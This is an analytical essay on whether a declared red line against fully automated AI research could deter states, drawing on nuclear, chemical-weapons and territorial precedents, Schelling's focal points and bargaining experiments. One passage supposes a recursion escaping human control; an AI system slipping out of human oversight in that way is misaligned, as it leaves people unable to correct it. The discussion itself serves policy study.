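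The 2015 nuclear agreement replaced these warnings with detailed limits and inspections. It kept Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb (Brewer and Nephew 2019, *Seeing Red in Trump's Iran Strategy*). The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. In April 2021 an explosion that many attributed to Israel cut the power at Iran's main enrichment plant. Within days Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, higher than ever before. By the end of that year, *A Redline for Iran?* (Brewer and Miller 2021) put the time Iran needed to produce enough material for a bomb at about a month. Building a weapon that a missile could carry would probably take another year or two, but inspectors did not track that work, so other states would find it harder to detect and stop.

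Iran's nuclear program is the best historical support for the premise that a red line protects activity that stops short of it. Iran used permitted activity to cut the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb from a year to a month, and it responded to sabotage by speeding up. But it then enriched uranium to close to weapons grade for about four years without building a stock of weapons-grade material, before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

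Iran may have valued being near the threshold for its own sake. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* reports that Iran offered in later talks to dilute its 60% uranium. The stock was therefore at least useful for bargaining. Lebovic (2016) argues in *Red Lines and Green Lights* that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused too much on where to set the red line. Lebovic thinks governments prefer such tangible indicators and pay too little attention to what their opponent wants.

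Syria tested Obama's red line on chemical weapons. Reports of small chemical attacks began within months of his warning, and in June 2013 the United States concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin, a nerve agent, several times on a small scale. Obama promised the rebels more support but ordered no strike. That August, Syrian forces attacked the Damascus suburb of Ghouta with sarin and killed hundreds of people. Britain's parliament voted against joining a military response, and Obama accepted a Russian plan for chemical disarmament instead. Lewis and Tertrais (2017), in *The Thick Red Line*, say the United States bungled the execution of its policy, whether or not the policy was wise. The threat did achieve something, since Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals while a strike still seemed possible.

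Syria then got around the limit by using chlorine, a common industrial chemical. Tertrais (2018), in *Syria*, explains that this was harder to punish because some of chlorine's effects resemble those of ordinary explosions, and investigators struggle to locate the source of munitions fired from the ground. Emmanuel Macron had promised in 2017 that France would respond to "any use of chemical weapons". By March 2018, France would respond only to proven use that had killed civilians, which gave Syria more room to use chemical weapons without a French response. Syria also returned to sarin in April 2017, and this time the United States bombed the airbase used for the attack.

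Tertrais reports another criticism of declared limits, that an opponent may take them as permission for everything below them. Brookings' *The Blurry Red Line* applies this criticism to Syria, where a red line for chemical weapons implied that the deaths of 70,000 Syrians by other means had not crossed one. The moral objection is serious, but it is weak evidence about how the Syrian government chose its methods, because the government was already shelling and bombing cities before Obama declared the red line. Tertrais also believes that Syria would probably have used far more sarin if Western governments had not reacted, although nobody can check this.

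Korea is often cited as the clearest example of implied permission. On 12 January 1950 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, described a Pacific defence perimeter that left out South Korea. North Korea invaded in June. The United States entered the war anyway, as Joseph Nye, a former Pentagon official, recalled in Project Syndicate.

Acheson's speech probably mattered less than its reputation suggests. In 1949, well before the speech, North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, had asked Stalin to support an invasion. *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) attributes North Korea's restraint that year to the large American force still in the South, which could have affected the outcome of a battle. Most of those troops had left by the middle of 1949, and the small contingent that remained in 1950 did not prevent the attack.

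North Korea took Seoul in three days, but Acheson had left South Korea outside the declared perimeter, so the invasion did not cross a declared limit. It was also an attempt to conquer a whole state, and a commentary in War on the Rocks warns against confusing such rare conquests with the limited faits accomplis that Altman studies. After the war, a clear boundary with American troops behind it seems to have changed North Korea's behavior. Another War on the Rocks article describes recurring probes of the US-South Korean alliance, calibrated to stay below the level that would bring retaliation.

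### The search for a sprint

None of the three targets rushed to cross a line because someone had named it. Iran stopped short of the declared quantity and later gradually exceeded it. Syria openly crossed the line with a large attack on Ghouta, but it had already made several smaller crossings, and the attack did nothing to make retaliation impossible.

The Cuban Missile Crisis is a closer match for the finish-line objection, which describes a state rushing in secret to present its rival with a finished fact. On 4 September 1962, John F. Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against placing offensive missiles in Cuba. Soviet crews were then hurrying to install such missiles in secret, and Nikita Khrushchev planned to reveal them once they were in place. An American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October, before the work was complete, and Khrushchev agreed two weeks later to withdraw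 the missiles. However, he had approved the plan in the spring, so Kennedy's warning can't have inspired it.

States have also rushed across lines that had been well known for years. Argentina did so in the Falklands. In 1999 Pakistani soldiers occupied mountain posts near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir, after Indian troops had left some of them for the winter. Both governments wanted the land and saw a chance of surprise. They already knew, without a new declaration, that the territory mattered to their opponents. Britain and India fought to reverse the seizures, and both largely succeeded within about ten weeks.

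These cases suggest that states rarely rush to cross a red line, and even more rarely do so because it was named. The cases are less reassuring about states that have already decided to cross. Kennedy's warning didn't stop the Soviet deployment, and Argentina and Pakistan both misjudged how hard their opponents would fight.

### What the record leaves out

Any collection of famous red lines overstates how often they fail. If a government quietly abandons its plan after a warning, no crisis follows and historians may have nothing to count. Robinson and colleagues give a less familiar example from 1992, when the United States threatened Algeria with sanctions for secretly building a heavy-water reactor. The threat played a major part in persuading Algeria to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accept inspections.

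Restraint alone doesn't prove that a threat worked. Iraq had large stocks of chemical weapons during the 1991 Gulf War but did not use them against the American-led coalition, even as it lost. CISAC's *Our Red Lines and Theirs* notes that the reason was still an open question two decades later. Iraq may have feared retaliation, or it may have held back for reasons unrelated to American warnings.

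Governments choose where to draw red lines, and this adds a second bias. Netanyahu spoke when Iran's stock of enriched uranium was already growing, and Obama spoke during a civil war in which the Syrian government already had chemical weapons. If governments save their warnings for dangerous situations, warnings and violations will occur together even when the warnings help prevent violations.

Suppose governments declare red lines in the 20 most dangerous of 100 disputes. The targets in those 20 would cross 60% of the time without a warning, but cross 30% of the time with one. In the other 80 disputes, the rate is 10%. An observer comparing the two groups would see three times the crossing rate where governments declared red lines, and might conclude that the warnings raised the risk, even though they halved it.

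Altman's list of land grabs has a similar limitation, since it can't show how many states considered taking territory and decided against it. World Politics Review's *Without Consensus, U.S. Red Lines Can't Force Action* names Cold War Berlin and the Korean Demilitarized Zone as lines that worked, and credits the American troops stationed at both. Because lines like these held, they add little to such a list.

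Both biases should make red lines look more provocative than they are, yet sprints are scarce even among the failures. This may be because governments could rarely have finished before others responded. Iran took years to get within a month of bomb material, and troops massing on a border are hard to hide. A much faster technology might therefore produce more sprints.

### What carries over to recursion

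The four weaknesses apply to recursion with little adjustment. Complete automation is a less arbitrary line than 5% enrichment, but it is imprecise, since laboratories might disagree about whether a researcher who approves an AI's plan each morning is still taking part. It is also incomplete, because a state could leave a handful of people in charge and get most of the speed of a recursion without crossing the line. Verification may be the greatest weakness, as Arnold's worry about missed crossings suggests.

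MIRI's worry about salami slicing fits these weaknesses better than the sprint does. Repeated slicing is rare in territorial disputes. Only a few cases since 1918 resemble it, including German expansion in the 1930s and the struggle over the Spratly Islands. *Salami Tactics* (2021) identifies five conditions that make it attractive: retaliation is costly, reversal is unlikely, each small gain is easy to make, the aggressor can calm fears about what it will take next, and there is more to gain. Automating AI research a little at a time meets at least four of these. Calming fears would be the hardest condition to meet, because a rival would worry less about any single step than about the superintelligence at the end.

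That fear also separates recursion from the seizure of an island, and it makes the threat behind MAIM more believable than a threat over a distant reef. But the first sign of a recursion might look trivial next to an invasion, even if it mattered more. It could be a report that AI systems had taken over the last remaining experiments in a foreign laboratory.

International law would make a response harder to justify. Robinson and colleagues explain that the traditional right of self-defence requires an armed attack, and that states may doubt a threat that would be illegal to carry out. Inspectors could at least accuse Iran of breaking its treaty obligations, but no treaty forbids a state from automating its own AI research.

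An AI red line differs most from earlier limits in how hard a crossing would be to reverse. Britain retook the Falklands after losing them. Iran's uranium was physical and measurable, and in December 2015 Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of it to Russia under the nuclear agreement. A state that completed an AI recursion would have models it could copy to another site and methods its researchers would remember. Even in Iran, bombing could not erase knowledge, as Ploughshares' *Military Action Will Not Solve the Challenge of Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) argues. JINSA's *Iran Baseline Report* (2026), which calls for a far more aggressive policy, criticizes American action for concentrating on known enrichment sites and achieving only incomplete and temporary results.

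The states in the historical cases often had time to delay their response, and several did. A rival facing a recursion might not have that time, and it would have less warning than Israel had in 2013. International inspectors regularly reported how many kilograms of 20% uranium Iran held, but no inspectors report how much of a foreign laboratory's AI research runs without people.

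## Schelling's focal points and the case for a clear line

Governments facing a possible recursion might have little time to negotiate and little reason to believe each other's promises. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) asks how people in that position can still settle on the same limit. His answer is the best argument for naming a clear red line.

### Coordination without communication

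Schelling begins with a couple who lose each other in a department store and have not agreed where to meet. Each will go wherever they expect the other to go, so they need a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too.

Schelling tried similar problems on what he called an unscientific sample, usually about 40 people. In one, two people had to meet in New York on a given date without agreeing on a place or time beforehand. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. In another, partners won a prize if both named the same side of a coin. Heads got 36 votes and tails got 6, so two respondents picked at random would have matched about three times in four. When he let people name any positive number, two-fifths chose 1.

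These answers were right only because enough people gave them. Schelling suspected that Grand Central was a popular choice because his respondents were in New Haven, Connecticut, and a sample from elsewhere might have chosen another place. A focal point also has to be unique. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house would all have met there, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one.

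Focal points kept much of their power when the players' interests diverged. In a second coin game, heads paid player A $3 and player B $2, while tails paid the reverse. Sixteen of 22 A's and 15 of 22 B's chose heads. If everyone had held out for $3, no pair would have matched. Schelling argued that the disadvantaged player often gives way because he knows the other expects him to.

In the game most like a red line, two players commanded opposing armies on a map. Each wanted as much land as possible without a battle, and had to send troops to a line without knowing where the other would stop. If their lines overlapped or left a large gap, they fought. Fourteen players on each side chose the river as their line. The other 15 drew 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings of opponents among them would have avoided a battle.

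Schelling also found that extra information could obscure a focal point. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to share a $25 tax bill without talking. Most divided it in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most people chose an equal split instead. He concluded that negotiators who dislike the obvious outcome can find several definitions for every term until nothing stands out. A government that wanted to keep automating could easily do this to the phrase "fully automated AI research".

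### Why limits in war are differences of kind

Enemies often want to keep a war from growing but can't meet to agree on limits. Schelling argued that they tend to settle on limits that differ in kind from the alternatives, because a limit that differs only in degree gives neither side a reason to expect the other to stop there.

The armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War did not use poison gas against each other. The rule "no gas" needed no explanation. A rule that permitted gas only against soldiers, or only in defence, might have made sense, but neither side could count on the other to think of the same one. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), a collection of extracts from Schelling's later book *Arms and Influence*, includes the same argument about nuclear weapons. If ten nuclear weapons are acceptable, it is hard to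 say why eleven are not. An army that makes an exception for one especially important bridge will soon find another target almost as important.

A limit in war has authority because each side recognises it and knows that the other does too. The physical effects of nuclear weapons don't explain why they are treated differently from conventional ones. By the late 1950s some were small enough for ground troops to use, and some strategists regarded them as another form of artillery. Schelling replied that this described what the weapons do and had little to do with how wars stay limited. The land a hundred miles north of the Soviet–Iranian border was much like the land a hundred miles south of it, yet an army that crossed the border would have transformed the war. Even a parallel of latitude can serve as a limit, as the 38th did in Korea.

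Such limits also grow stronger the longer states observe them. In 1964 Lyndon Johnson said that no nation had used a nuclear weapon in war for 19 years, and that to do so now would be a political decision of the highest order. Schelling thought the decision would be so grave partly because of those 19 years. In a 2008 preface to *Arms and Influence* (1966), he counted five or six wars since 1945 in which one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them. *Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize Speech* leaves open whether this restraint came from careful design or from luck.

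Governments can strengthen or weaken a distinction. Schelling suggested that a government wanting freedom to use nuclear weapons could start by using "nuclear dynamite" to move earth on construction projects. One that wanted to preserve the distinction could negotiate a ban on nuclear tests, and even discussing a ban at length would help. By the same logic, talks about recursion might strengthen a red line on it even if they ended without a treaty. A developer that treated each new step in automation as routine would weaken that line.

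The limit on gas may have been unusually easy to respect. A reader commenting on Isegoria's extracts argues that gas had little military value, since it depended on the weather and took up supply space that commanders preferred to use for high explosives. If so, neither side gave up much, whereas a state that held back from recursion might believe it was giving up dominance over everyone else. Nuclear weapons are a better precedent, because the United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan both lost wars without using them, though neither country's survival depended on winning.

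### How a shared expectation holds a line

Suppose two governments would each rather stop short of recursion than race, provided the other stops too. To stop, each must expect the other to stop and believe that the other expects the same of it. A public declaration helps because both governments hear it and each knows that the other has heard it.

The other side doesn't have to accept the proposal, or even answer. Schelling imagines two people in an aeroplane. One idly remarks that if he ever had to meet somebody down there, he would head for the highest hill. If they then have to parachute out separately, the other will go to the hill, even if he privately thought the idea was stupid, because neither has any other suggestion to go on.

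Once both sides expect a line to hold, crossing it suggests that whoever crossed it will go further. A negotiator who has demanded 60% and retreats to 50% can plausibly stop there, but one who retreats to 49% looks likely to keep going. An army that advances past the river gives its enemy no reason to think it will stop at the next field. The side that tolerates a crossing also weakens its own position. Schelling argued that if the Soviet Union had accepted a small incursion without a dramatic reply, it would have admitted that its territory was open to a gradually widening war. Similarly, a government that ignored a small recursion would find it hard to object to a larger one.

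A sharp line gives rivals a reason to respond to small crossings, which makes salami slicing at the line less attractive. But it may also encourage a state that has decided to cross to go far past the line quickly. If ten AI researchers working without human direction would provoke the same response as ten thousand, that state has no reason to start with ten. A sharp line could therefore lead to fewer crossings, but larger and faster ones.

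Once either side had used a nuclear weapon, neither would have an obvious place to stop. The American defence official Paul Nitze raised this objection to Schelling's advice in the Berlin crisis of 1961, which was to consider using a few nuclear weapons to show resolve. If one side used three, Nitze said, the other might use six and the first might reply with twelve, until one of them launched a full first strike to gain the advantage. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's legacy, argues that little in the proposal would have been stabilising. The advice also fits poorly with Schelling's argument that "no nuclear weapons" was the only obvious limit on their use.

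### When stopping is the best reply

The payoffs below show why a clear line can hold only if crossing it alone is not too rewarding. Each cell gives A's payoff first. The 10 and the 1 come from Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. The −10 for a state that stops while its rival crosses is invented, and T is the payoff for crossing alone.

| | B stops | B crosses |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 10, 10 | −10, T |
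| A crosses | T, −10 | 1, 1 |

Suppose T is 6. If B stops, A does better to stop, because 10 is more than 6. If B crosses, A does better to cross, because 1 is more than −10. Mutual restraint and mutual crossing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each state expects. If q is the probability that the rival crosses, stopping is better when

10(1 − q) − 10q > 6(1 − q) + q

This holds when q is below 4/15, or about 27%. A government that put the risk at 40% would cross. If a clear line brought its estimate down to 15%, it would stop, even with the same prize and penalty.

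Now suppose T is 14. Crossing is better whatever the rival does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Both states cross and get 1 each, though each would have got 10 if both had stopped. A focal point can't help them, because even a government certain that its rival would stop would get 14 by crossing and only 10 by stopping.

A credible threat of sabotage lowers T. Once T is below 10, the shared expectation created by the focal point can keep both states behind the line. Preparation on the permitted side of the line raises T again, so even a perfectly clear line could fail.

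The two states might also face different temptations. If T is 6 for one and 14 for the other, the second will cross the line, and so will the first if it realises this.

The table also shows why common knowledge matters. Suppose T is 6 for both states, and each sees a 20% chance that the other is a determined racer who will cross regardless. That is below the 27% threshold, so each would stop if it trusted an ordinary rival to stop. But if each also sees a 10% chance that an ordinary rival will cross out of fear, the total risk becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28%, so both cross. A public line would not stop a determined racer, but it could remove much of the fear that pushes ordinary states over the threshold.

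A declaration is weaker evidence of what the declaring state intends. A lost husband who could shout "I'll be at the information booth" would have no reason to lie. In the payoff table, however, a state always does better when its rival stops, whether the state itself plans to stop or to cross. A government secretly preparing a recursion would therefore be happy to announce that everyone should refrain from one, so its rival would need evidence beyond the announcement.

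### Is recursion a difference of kind?

The red line "no fully automated AI research" has some of the simplicity Schelling looked for. It is set at the point where humans do none of the work, whereas anyone could ask why a limit of 80% automation shouldn't be 81%.

Treating zero human work as special also makes practical sense, because any human work that remains can limit the pace of research. Suppose people and AI systems work in turn, so the AI must wait while a person works. If people still do a tenth of the original work at their usual pace, research can't go more than ten times faster, however fast the AI systems are. If they do a hundredth, the limit is 100 times.

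By the same arithmetic, a laboratory could in principle, without crossing the line, reach the tenfold speed-up that worried Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang while people still did a tenth of the work. Limits on chips and experiments would make this harder, but they would also slow a full recursion.

The recursion line also differs from "no gas" because it forbids the last step in an activity that both states may have been expanding for years, whereas an army that respects "no gas" never fires the first shell. A ban on recursion is more like a rule that allows any amount of gas as long as a soldier approves each shell. "No AI in AI research" would be a closer counterpart to "no gas", but AI already assists with so much of that work that states are unlikely to stop there.

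Schelling joked that a child invented salami tactics. Told to stay out of the water, the child puts only his feet in. The parent lets this pass, and before long is calling to him not to swim out of sight. The recursion line resembles that last request. It may still be worth drawing, but by the time it applies, states have already gone a long way in developing AI.

A line can still serve as a limit if progress towards it is gradual. A laboratory may produce much the same work the day after it removes its last human researcher as the day before, just as a small nuclear weapon may do no more damage than a large conventional bombardment. Schelling's limits can be arbitrary, but both sides must be able to tell whether someone has crossed them. It is clear whether an army has crossed a river, but not whether a laboratory has crossed the line if a few people still approve the AI's plans.

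Schelling proposed a test for nuclear limits that would also suit AI. Several people separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, in as much detail as they like, and win a prize only if they all write the same one. He predicted that simple, all-or-nothing limits would do best. If American and Chinese officials tried this with AI, some might write "no fully automated AI research". Others might choose a cap on computing power, a ban on superintelligence, or one of the other dangerous capabilities in the appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy*. Their answers would then differ, and nobody would win the prize.

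A declaration could make recursion stand out from these alternatives. Schelling thought a proposal could stay prominent even after the other side rejected it, provided nobody made a competing one. Recursion therefore looks like a possible focal point, but governments would have to make it one. Unlike Schelling's commanders, who settled on the river unprompted, they could not expect each other to settle on recursion without a declaration.

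### What happens when interests diverge

Later experiments confirm that people coordinate well when they don't care which outcome they reach, but many do much worse when they do care. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, had pairs choose between two options without communicating, and paid them only if their choices matched. The options were labeled X and Y, and X was the more prominent label.

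*Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, a review by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), reports the results. When every match paid both players $5, 76% chose X, and two players picked at random would have matched 64% of the time. The researchers then paid one player slightly more for matching on X and the other slightly more for matching on Y. A difference of ten cents lowered the matching rate to 38%, below the 50% expected from coin tosses. The players who earned more from X had become less likely to choose it than their partners were. With differences of $1 and $5, most players on both sides chose the option that paid them more, and the matching rates were 46% and 47%.

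Another game in the same project used Chicago skyscrapers as meeting places. Participants were asked to imagine playing with a University of Chicago student, according to the web appendix to *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*. How people play with imagined partners is weak evidence of how they play with real ones, but the games with X and Y support the same conclusion.

Isoni and another group of colleagues got results more favourable to Schelling in 2013, with a game that looked more like bargaining. Players saw a nine-by-nine grid with a base for each of them and discs worth money. Each player privately claimed one or more discs, and both got nothing if they both claimed any of the same discs. In some two-disc games, each disc was near a different player's base, which suggested an obvious division, while in others the discs' positions gave no such clue. The table shows how much of the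 available money the players could expect to earn.

| Values of the two discs | Each disc near one base | Discs in neutral positions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

In this experiment, a small conflict of interest weakened the focal point but did not destroy it. With discs worth 6 and 5, more than three-quarters of players claimed the nearer one. The benefit of an obvious division was about 38 percentage points when the discs had equal values, but it fell to 16, then 6, then 2 as the values moved apart, and the 2-point benefit was not statistically significant. A red line is more like a division of territory than a choice between two letters, so this experiment is probably the better guide. It still suggests that a conspicuous line would do little if one state had far more to lose by accepting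 it.

Unequal payoffs alone do less damage to coordination. Isoni and colleagues describe a "pizza night" game in which one player earned more wherever the pair met, so the two had no reason to disagree about the place. These pairs coordinated less well than pairs with equal payoffs, but better than pairs whose members preferred different places. Stopping at recursion would leave the leading AI power ahead, and the follower might accept that. The follower would be harder to satisfy if it wanted an earlier limit, such as a cap on computing power, that would make the leader give up more.

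Governments also lack information that most of these players had, because they can usually only estimate how much a rival values a recursion. In later versions of the disc game, some players likewise knew only what the discs were worth to themselves. They claimed the nearer disc less often than players who knew for certain that their interests conflicted.

Speaking first can greatly help two sides coordinate. Cooper and colleagues (1993) had pairs of players choose between two agreements, each worth 600 points to one player and 200 to the other. The pairs settled on the first player's favourite 19% of the time. When that player could send one non-binding message beforehand, the figure rose to 96%. This supports declaring a red line unilaterally when both sides would rather agree than not. It offers less support in an AI race, because players in this game got nothing if they failed to match,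 whereas a state that crosses the line alone might take all the gains.

A limit's simplicity may matter less if rivals have time to negotiate. In a 2014 experiment, pairs had 90 seconds to exchange offers over the discs. The players tried first to claim all the money and then to divide it as equally as they could. The position of the discs mattered mainly when several divisions were equally good on both counts. American and Chinese officials with months to talk might likewise care more about whether a limit was fair than whether it was obvious.

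Which option stands out can also vary between countries. In a game with three coloured options, Indian players were more likely than Americans to follow a prompt towards an unequal outcome, while Americans responded more strongly to a prompt towards an equal one. An AI red line that seems natural to the US government may therefore not seem natural to the Chinese government.

Most of these experiments involved individuals playing once for a few dollars. One study found that two-person teams chose the focal option more often than individuals did, which is mildly encouraging, since governments usually decide in groups. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger stakes helped when both players earned the same from each match, but made no difference when one earned more than the other. The largest payments were only three times the standard ones, so the study can't show how leaders would behave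 if they thought their country's survival was at stake.

### Known and uncertain thresholds

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg designed climate change experiments to test whether people will respect a known limit. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), groups of ten students could buy chips to prevent a catastrophe that would cost each of them €15. Each student could buy ten chips at 10 cents and another ten at €1, and every chip earned each group member 5 cents. They could propose a target and make non-binding pledges before buying.

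In an experiment, most groups of students bought enough chips to prevent a catastrophe when they knew that 150 would suffice. Cooperation collapsed when the threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200. Uncertainty about how much the catastrophe would cost had no such effect.

The incentives explain the difference, because uncertainty about the threshold turns a coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma. If a group has 149 chips and needs 150, the next chip saves its buyer €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip above 100 lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, plus the usual 5 cents, which is less than the €1 the chip costs. The same chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole, so each student would like somebody else to buy it.

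In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range within which the threshold could fall. Groups often avoided the catastrophe when the range was narrow and almost never did when it was wide. With the 2012 payoffs, buying another €1 chip becomes worthwhile for an individual once the range is narrower than about 16 chips. A threshold may therefore not have to be exact, as long as everyone knows roughly where it is.

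These results favour a precise red line over a vague one. But they also support the premise that drawing a line implicitly permits whatever falls short of it. Once a group has 150 chips, another costs €1 and returns only 5 cents to its buyer, so nobody has a reason to buy more as a margin of safety. Two governments could similarly comply with a ban on recursion while automating everything except the final step.

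The experiments differ from MAIM most in how the threshold works. In the laboratory, crossing it harms everyone automatically, and nobody can escape by moving quickly. A red line depends on enforcement by a rival, which might miss the crossing, hesitate, or respond too late. The closest parallel to the students' catastrophe is a recursion that escapes human control, which would also harm both sides. But nobody knows at what level of automation that danger becomes serious, and it could begin well before the last human researcher leaves.

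## Threats that leave something to chance as an alternative to a fixed line

A government that wants to deter a recursion could make its rival's position more dangerous with every step the rival takes, without promising to attack at any particular one. Schelling set out the logic of such threats in "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", chapter 8 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, and returned to it in "The Manipulation of Risk", a chapter of *Arms and Influence*.

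### Why a risk is easier to believe than a certainty

In Schelling's example, a man in a rowing boat threatens to tip it over and drown both himself and his companion unless his companion rows. Schelling expects the companion to ignore the threat, because carrying it out would be suicidal. But if the man starts rocking the boat, his companion has a reason to row. The rocking creates only a small chance of drowning, which the man may be willing to accept, and the boat could tip over even if he never means it to.

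A threat to start a nuclear war is like the threat to tip the boat. Governments can rock the boat, or raise the risk of such a war, by fighting a limited war, sending troops into a disputed area or putting their forces on alert. They can't do it with words alone. As Schelling points out, a government can't just announce that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today.

The danger must also be partly outside the threatener's control. A government that says it may retaliate, depending on how it feels at the time, admits that the choice is still its own, and its opponent can guess that it will prefer not to. In Schelling's version, the threatener says, "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure." The doubt comes from false alarms, misread intentions, officers who panic, and decisions that depend on who is in the room.

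Strategists often described the American troops in Europe as a trip wire that would either set off a general war or fail. Schelling preferred to picture a series of trip wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, with the daily probability of war rising as the enemy moved from one to the next. Mistakes are less dangerous under this arrangement. If a state threatens certain war and its opponent can't stop in time, the state must either fight or lose its credibility. If it threatens a one-in-twenty chance of war, it will probably avoid both. A lucky escape doesn't discredit the threat, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't prove the game safe.

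Schelling pictures the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper and has loose ground. A person on it may slip despite his best efforts and drag down whoever is roped to him. If he instead had firm footing at the edge of a cliff, he could look down and decide whether to jump, and nobody would believe he would.

In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling adds a rule to chess to show the difference between a fixed line and a threat that leaves something to chance. If White's knight and Black's queen have both crossed the middle of the board, the game ends in disaster for both players. The player who crosses first is fairly safe, because the other could cross only by causing the disaster on purpose. In a second version, a referee rolls a die after each move while both pieces are across, and disaster follows only if it lands on one. The second player can now cross without making disaster certain,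 so crossing first is no longer enough to keep the other player back. If neither piece withdraws, the chance of disaster reaches 52% after four rolls.

### How much risk a state will bear

Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, turns this contest into a formal model. A state gains w if it prevails, loses s if it backs down, and loses d if events run out of control. If it can prevail by accepting a probability r of disaster, it will hold on as long as

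w(1 − r) − dr ≥ −s

The largest risk that satisfies this condition is

R = (w + s) / (w + d)

Powell calls R the state's resolve, and other theorists call it *critical risk*. If w is 50, s is 10 and d is 550, R is 60/600, or 10%. A state will bear more risk if it has more to gain by winning or more to lose by giving way, and less if the disaster would be worse.

Critical risk is the most risk a state would accept, and states usually stop well short of it. The formula assumes that a state that runs the risk and avoids disaster is certain to win, but a real government can't know when its opponent will quit. In one of Powell's examples, each state sees an even chance that the other's critical risk is 10% or less. A state whose own critical risk is 10% then runs a risk of only about 1.5%.

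Powell compares the contest to an auction in which the highest bidder wins but everyone pays the second-highest bid. The bids are amounts of risk. If both sides know who would bid more, the side that would bid less has no reason to bid, so there is no crisis. Crises occur when each side thinks it may be the more resolute.

The model needs an outcome that both states consider worse than giving in. That assumption is safe for nuclear war in most disputes, but less safe in a race to superintelligence. A state might lose little by stopping if its rival stops too, but stopping could mean permanent subjection if the rival carries on. Raising s from 10 to 400 in the example lifts critical risk from 10% to 75%. If losing the race were as bad as the disaster, critical risk would be 100% and no level of risk would make the state stop. The fear of losing the race that makes sabotage plausible therefore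 also makes a racing state hard to deter.

*Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* (2025), a more recent model of unintended nuclear war, avoids this difficulty by assuming the two states are fighting over something important but not existential. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can't make that assumption, because their scheme depends on the claim that superintelligence threatens a rival's survival.

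### A slope in place of a line

Applied to AI, Schelling's slope would mean that the risk of sabotage rose as AI replaced human researchers. A rival might only spy on a laboratory that had automated most of its programming, interfere covertly once AI systems were choosing the experiments, and consider open attack when hardly any human researchers remained. The state being threatened would have no single threshold to race past and no large range of automation that was safe from sabotage.

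Threats that leave something to chance may also match how the danger develops. Delaney, writing for IAPS, argues that superintelligence has no discrete threshold at which a one-week lead would bring supremacy, because supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", unevenly across fields. If they are right, a threat that grows with the gap makes more sense than one that appears all at once.

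But a danger that builds up over time can still give a state a reason to hurry. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a project has a 10% chance of being sabotaged in each month it runs. Over 12 months, the chance of sabotage is 1 − 0.9^12, or 72%. Over a three-month sprint, it is 1 − 0.9^3, or 27%. A state that would accept a risk of up to 50% would reject the slow project and choose the sprint. The monthly risk would have to rise to about 34% to make the sprint as dangerous as the slow project.

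Powell's model doesn't have this problem. He cites the economist Barry Nalebuff's finding that if crises become dangerous more quickly, states drop out sooner and run the same total risk. Time doesn't matter in the model because a state wins only when its opponent gives up. But a state running a recursion can also win by completing it, so speed helps as well as stubbornness.

Making the risk rise with automation does not remove the reward for speed. Suppose the monthly chance of sabotage is 2% in an early stage of automation, 10% in a middle stage and 35% in the last. A state that spends four months in each stage has an 89% chance of being sabotaged, while one that spends a month in each has a 43% chance. Speed would bring no advantage only if a project moving four times as fast faced roughly four times the monthly risk.

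Governments might be able to arrange this, since danger rarely stays constant in a crisis. Martin Hellman estimates that the worst month of the Cuban Missile Crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of the total risk of nuclear deterrence failing over 66 years. At 10%, that month would have been nearly 90 times as dangerous as the average other month. A sudden rush to automate could alarm rivals in a similar way, but only if they noticed within weeks.

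A more dependable advantage of gradual risk over a fixed line is that it makes preparation dangerous too. Suppose a state prepares for 11 months so that it can finish a recursion in one. If it faces no risk until it crosses the line and a 34% risk after that, its total risk is 34%. If each month of preparation also carries a 5% risk, the total is 63%.

Gaining that advantage risks harming states that never intended to cross the line. A state that made the same preparations and then stopped would still have had a 43% chance of being sabotaged by the end of the 11 months. Schelling's threats work because the opponent can reduce the danger by withdrawing, so a state gains little by stopping if rivals go on sabotaging it afterward.

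### The dispute over ambiguity

Governments could also avoid giving rivals a clear target to sprint toward by refusing to say what would trigger a response. Hendrycks and Khoja defend such strategic ambiguity with an example from cyber deterrence. The United States threatens to answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear force but leaves the threshold unclear, and no rival has tested it by taking down the power grid.

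The example is weaker than it looks because rivals may have had little reason to black out American cities in peacetime, even without a nuclear threat. A blackout would also be obvious, so the uncertainty is about how much damage would be too much, while a government trying to deter AI recursion might not know whether anything had happened at all.

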